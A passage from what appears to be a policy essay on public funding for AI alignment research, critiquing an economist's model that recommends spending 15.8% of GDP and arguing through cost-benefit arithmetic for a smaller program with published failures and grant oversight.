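where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes it. In his main case the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million runs with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, although in a third of the runs the best amount is zero. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and the article puts it at over $310 billion a year.

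These percentages are probably too high. In the main case, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The cost is four times the benefit, so the recommended spending can't be right on the model's own figures. This seems to be because Jones measures the value of a life in years of income but counts ten years of spending as if it were one. If this is corrected, even the first dollar spent in his main case would return only about 40 cents.

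But the case for spending $10 billion a year, about 0.03% of GDP, doesn't depend on Jones's model. The first dollars spent on a small field could easily do far more than he assumes. The United States has about 340 million people. With each life valued at $10 million, a program that costs $100 billion over ten years is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 3 in 100,000. If the risk is 1%, the program has to remove only 0.3% of it. The program would still be worth its cost if nine-tenths of the projects were useless, provided that the rest together achieved this reduction. On these figures, a government would be making a mistake if it rejected the program because many projects would fail.

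That calculation covers the whole program, but a smaller one might do nearly as well. Suppose $1 billion a year would lower the risk by 10 in 100,000, and $10 billion a year would lower it by 11 in 100,000. The larger program would be worth about $370 billion and cost $100 billion in total, but the extra $90 billion would lower the risk by only 1 in 100,000, which is worth $34 billion. In that case, the government should choose the smaller program and spend the rest on something else that reduces the same risk, such as enforcement.

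High stakes also make harmful projects worse. A bad program could produce tests that wrongly show a dangerous model to be safe, leading a company to release it. It could also speed up AI development, or fund so much weak research that good work is hard to find. Suppose a $100 billion program has an 80% chance of lowering the risk by 10 in 100,000 and a 20% chance of raising it by 30 in 100,000. On average it lowers the risk by 2 in 100,000, which is worth $68 billion, less than the program costs. If the chance of harm were 30%, the program would raise the risk by 2 in 100,000 on average.

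So a funder should worry much less about some kinds of waste than others. If it buys GPUs that stand idle for a few months, or pays two teams to build the same test, it loses only money and a little time. An honest experiment that fails can save other people from trying the same thing. But a weak project can take up a year of a good supervisor's time, which money can't quickly replace, and a method that wrongly reassures developers could do far more harm.

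In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee criticizes poor oversight of grants. The bill would require agencies to report any program that runs more than 10% over its budget, and inspectors general to review how agencies spend grant money. An alignment program should therefore state in advance how many of its projects it expects to fail, and publish the failures along with the successes. Legislators who first learned of the failures from an inspector's report might cut the good projects too.
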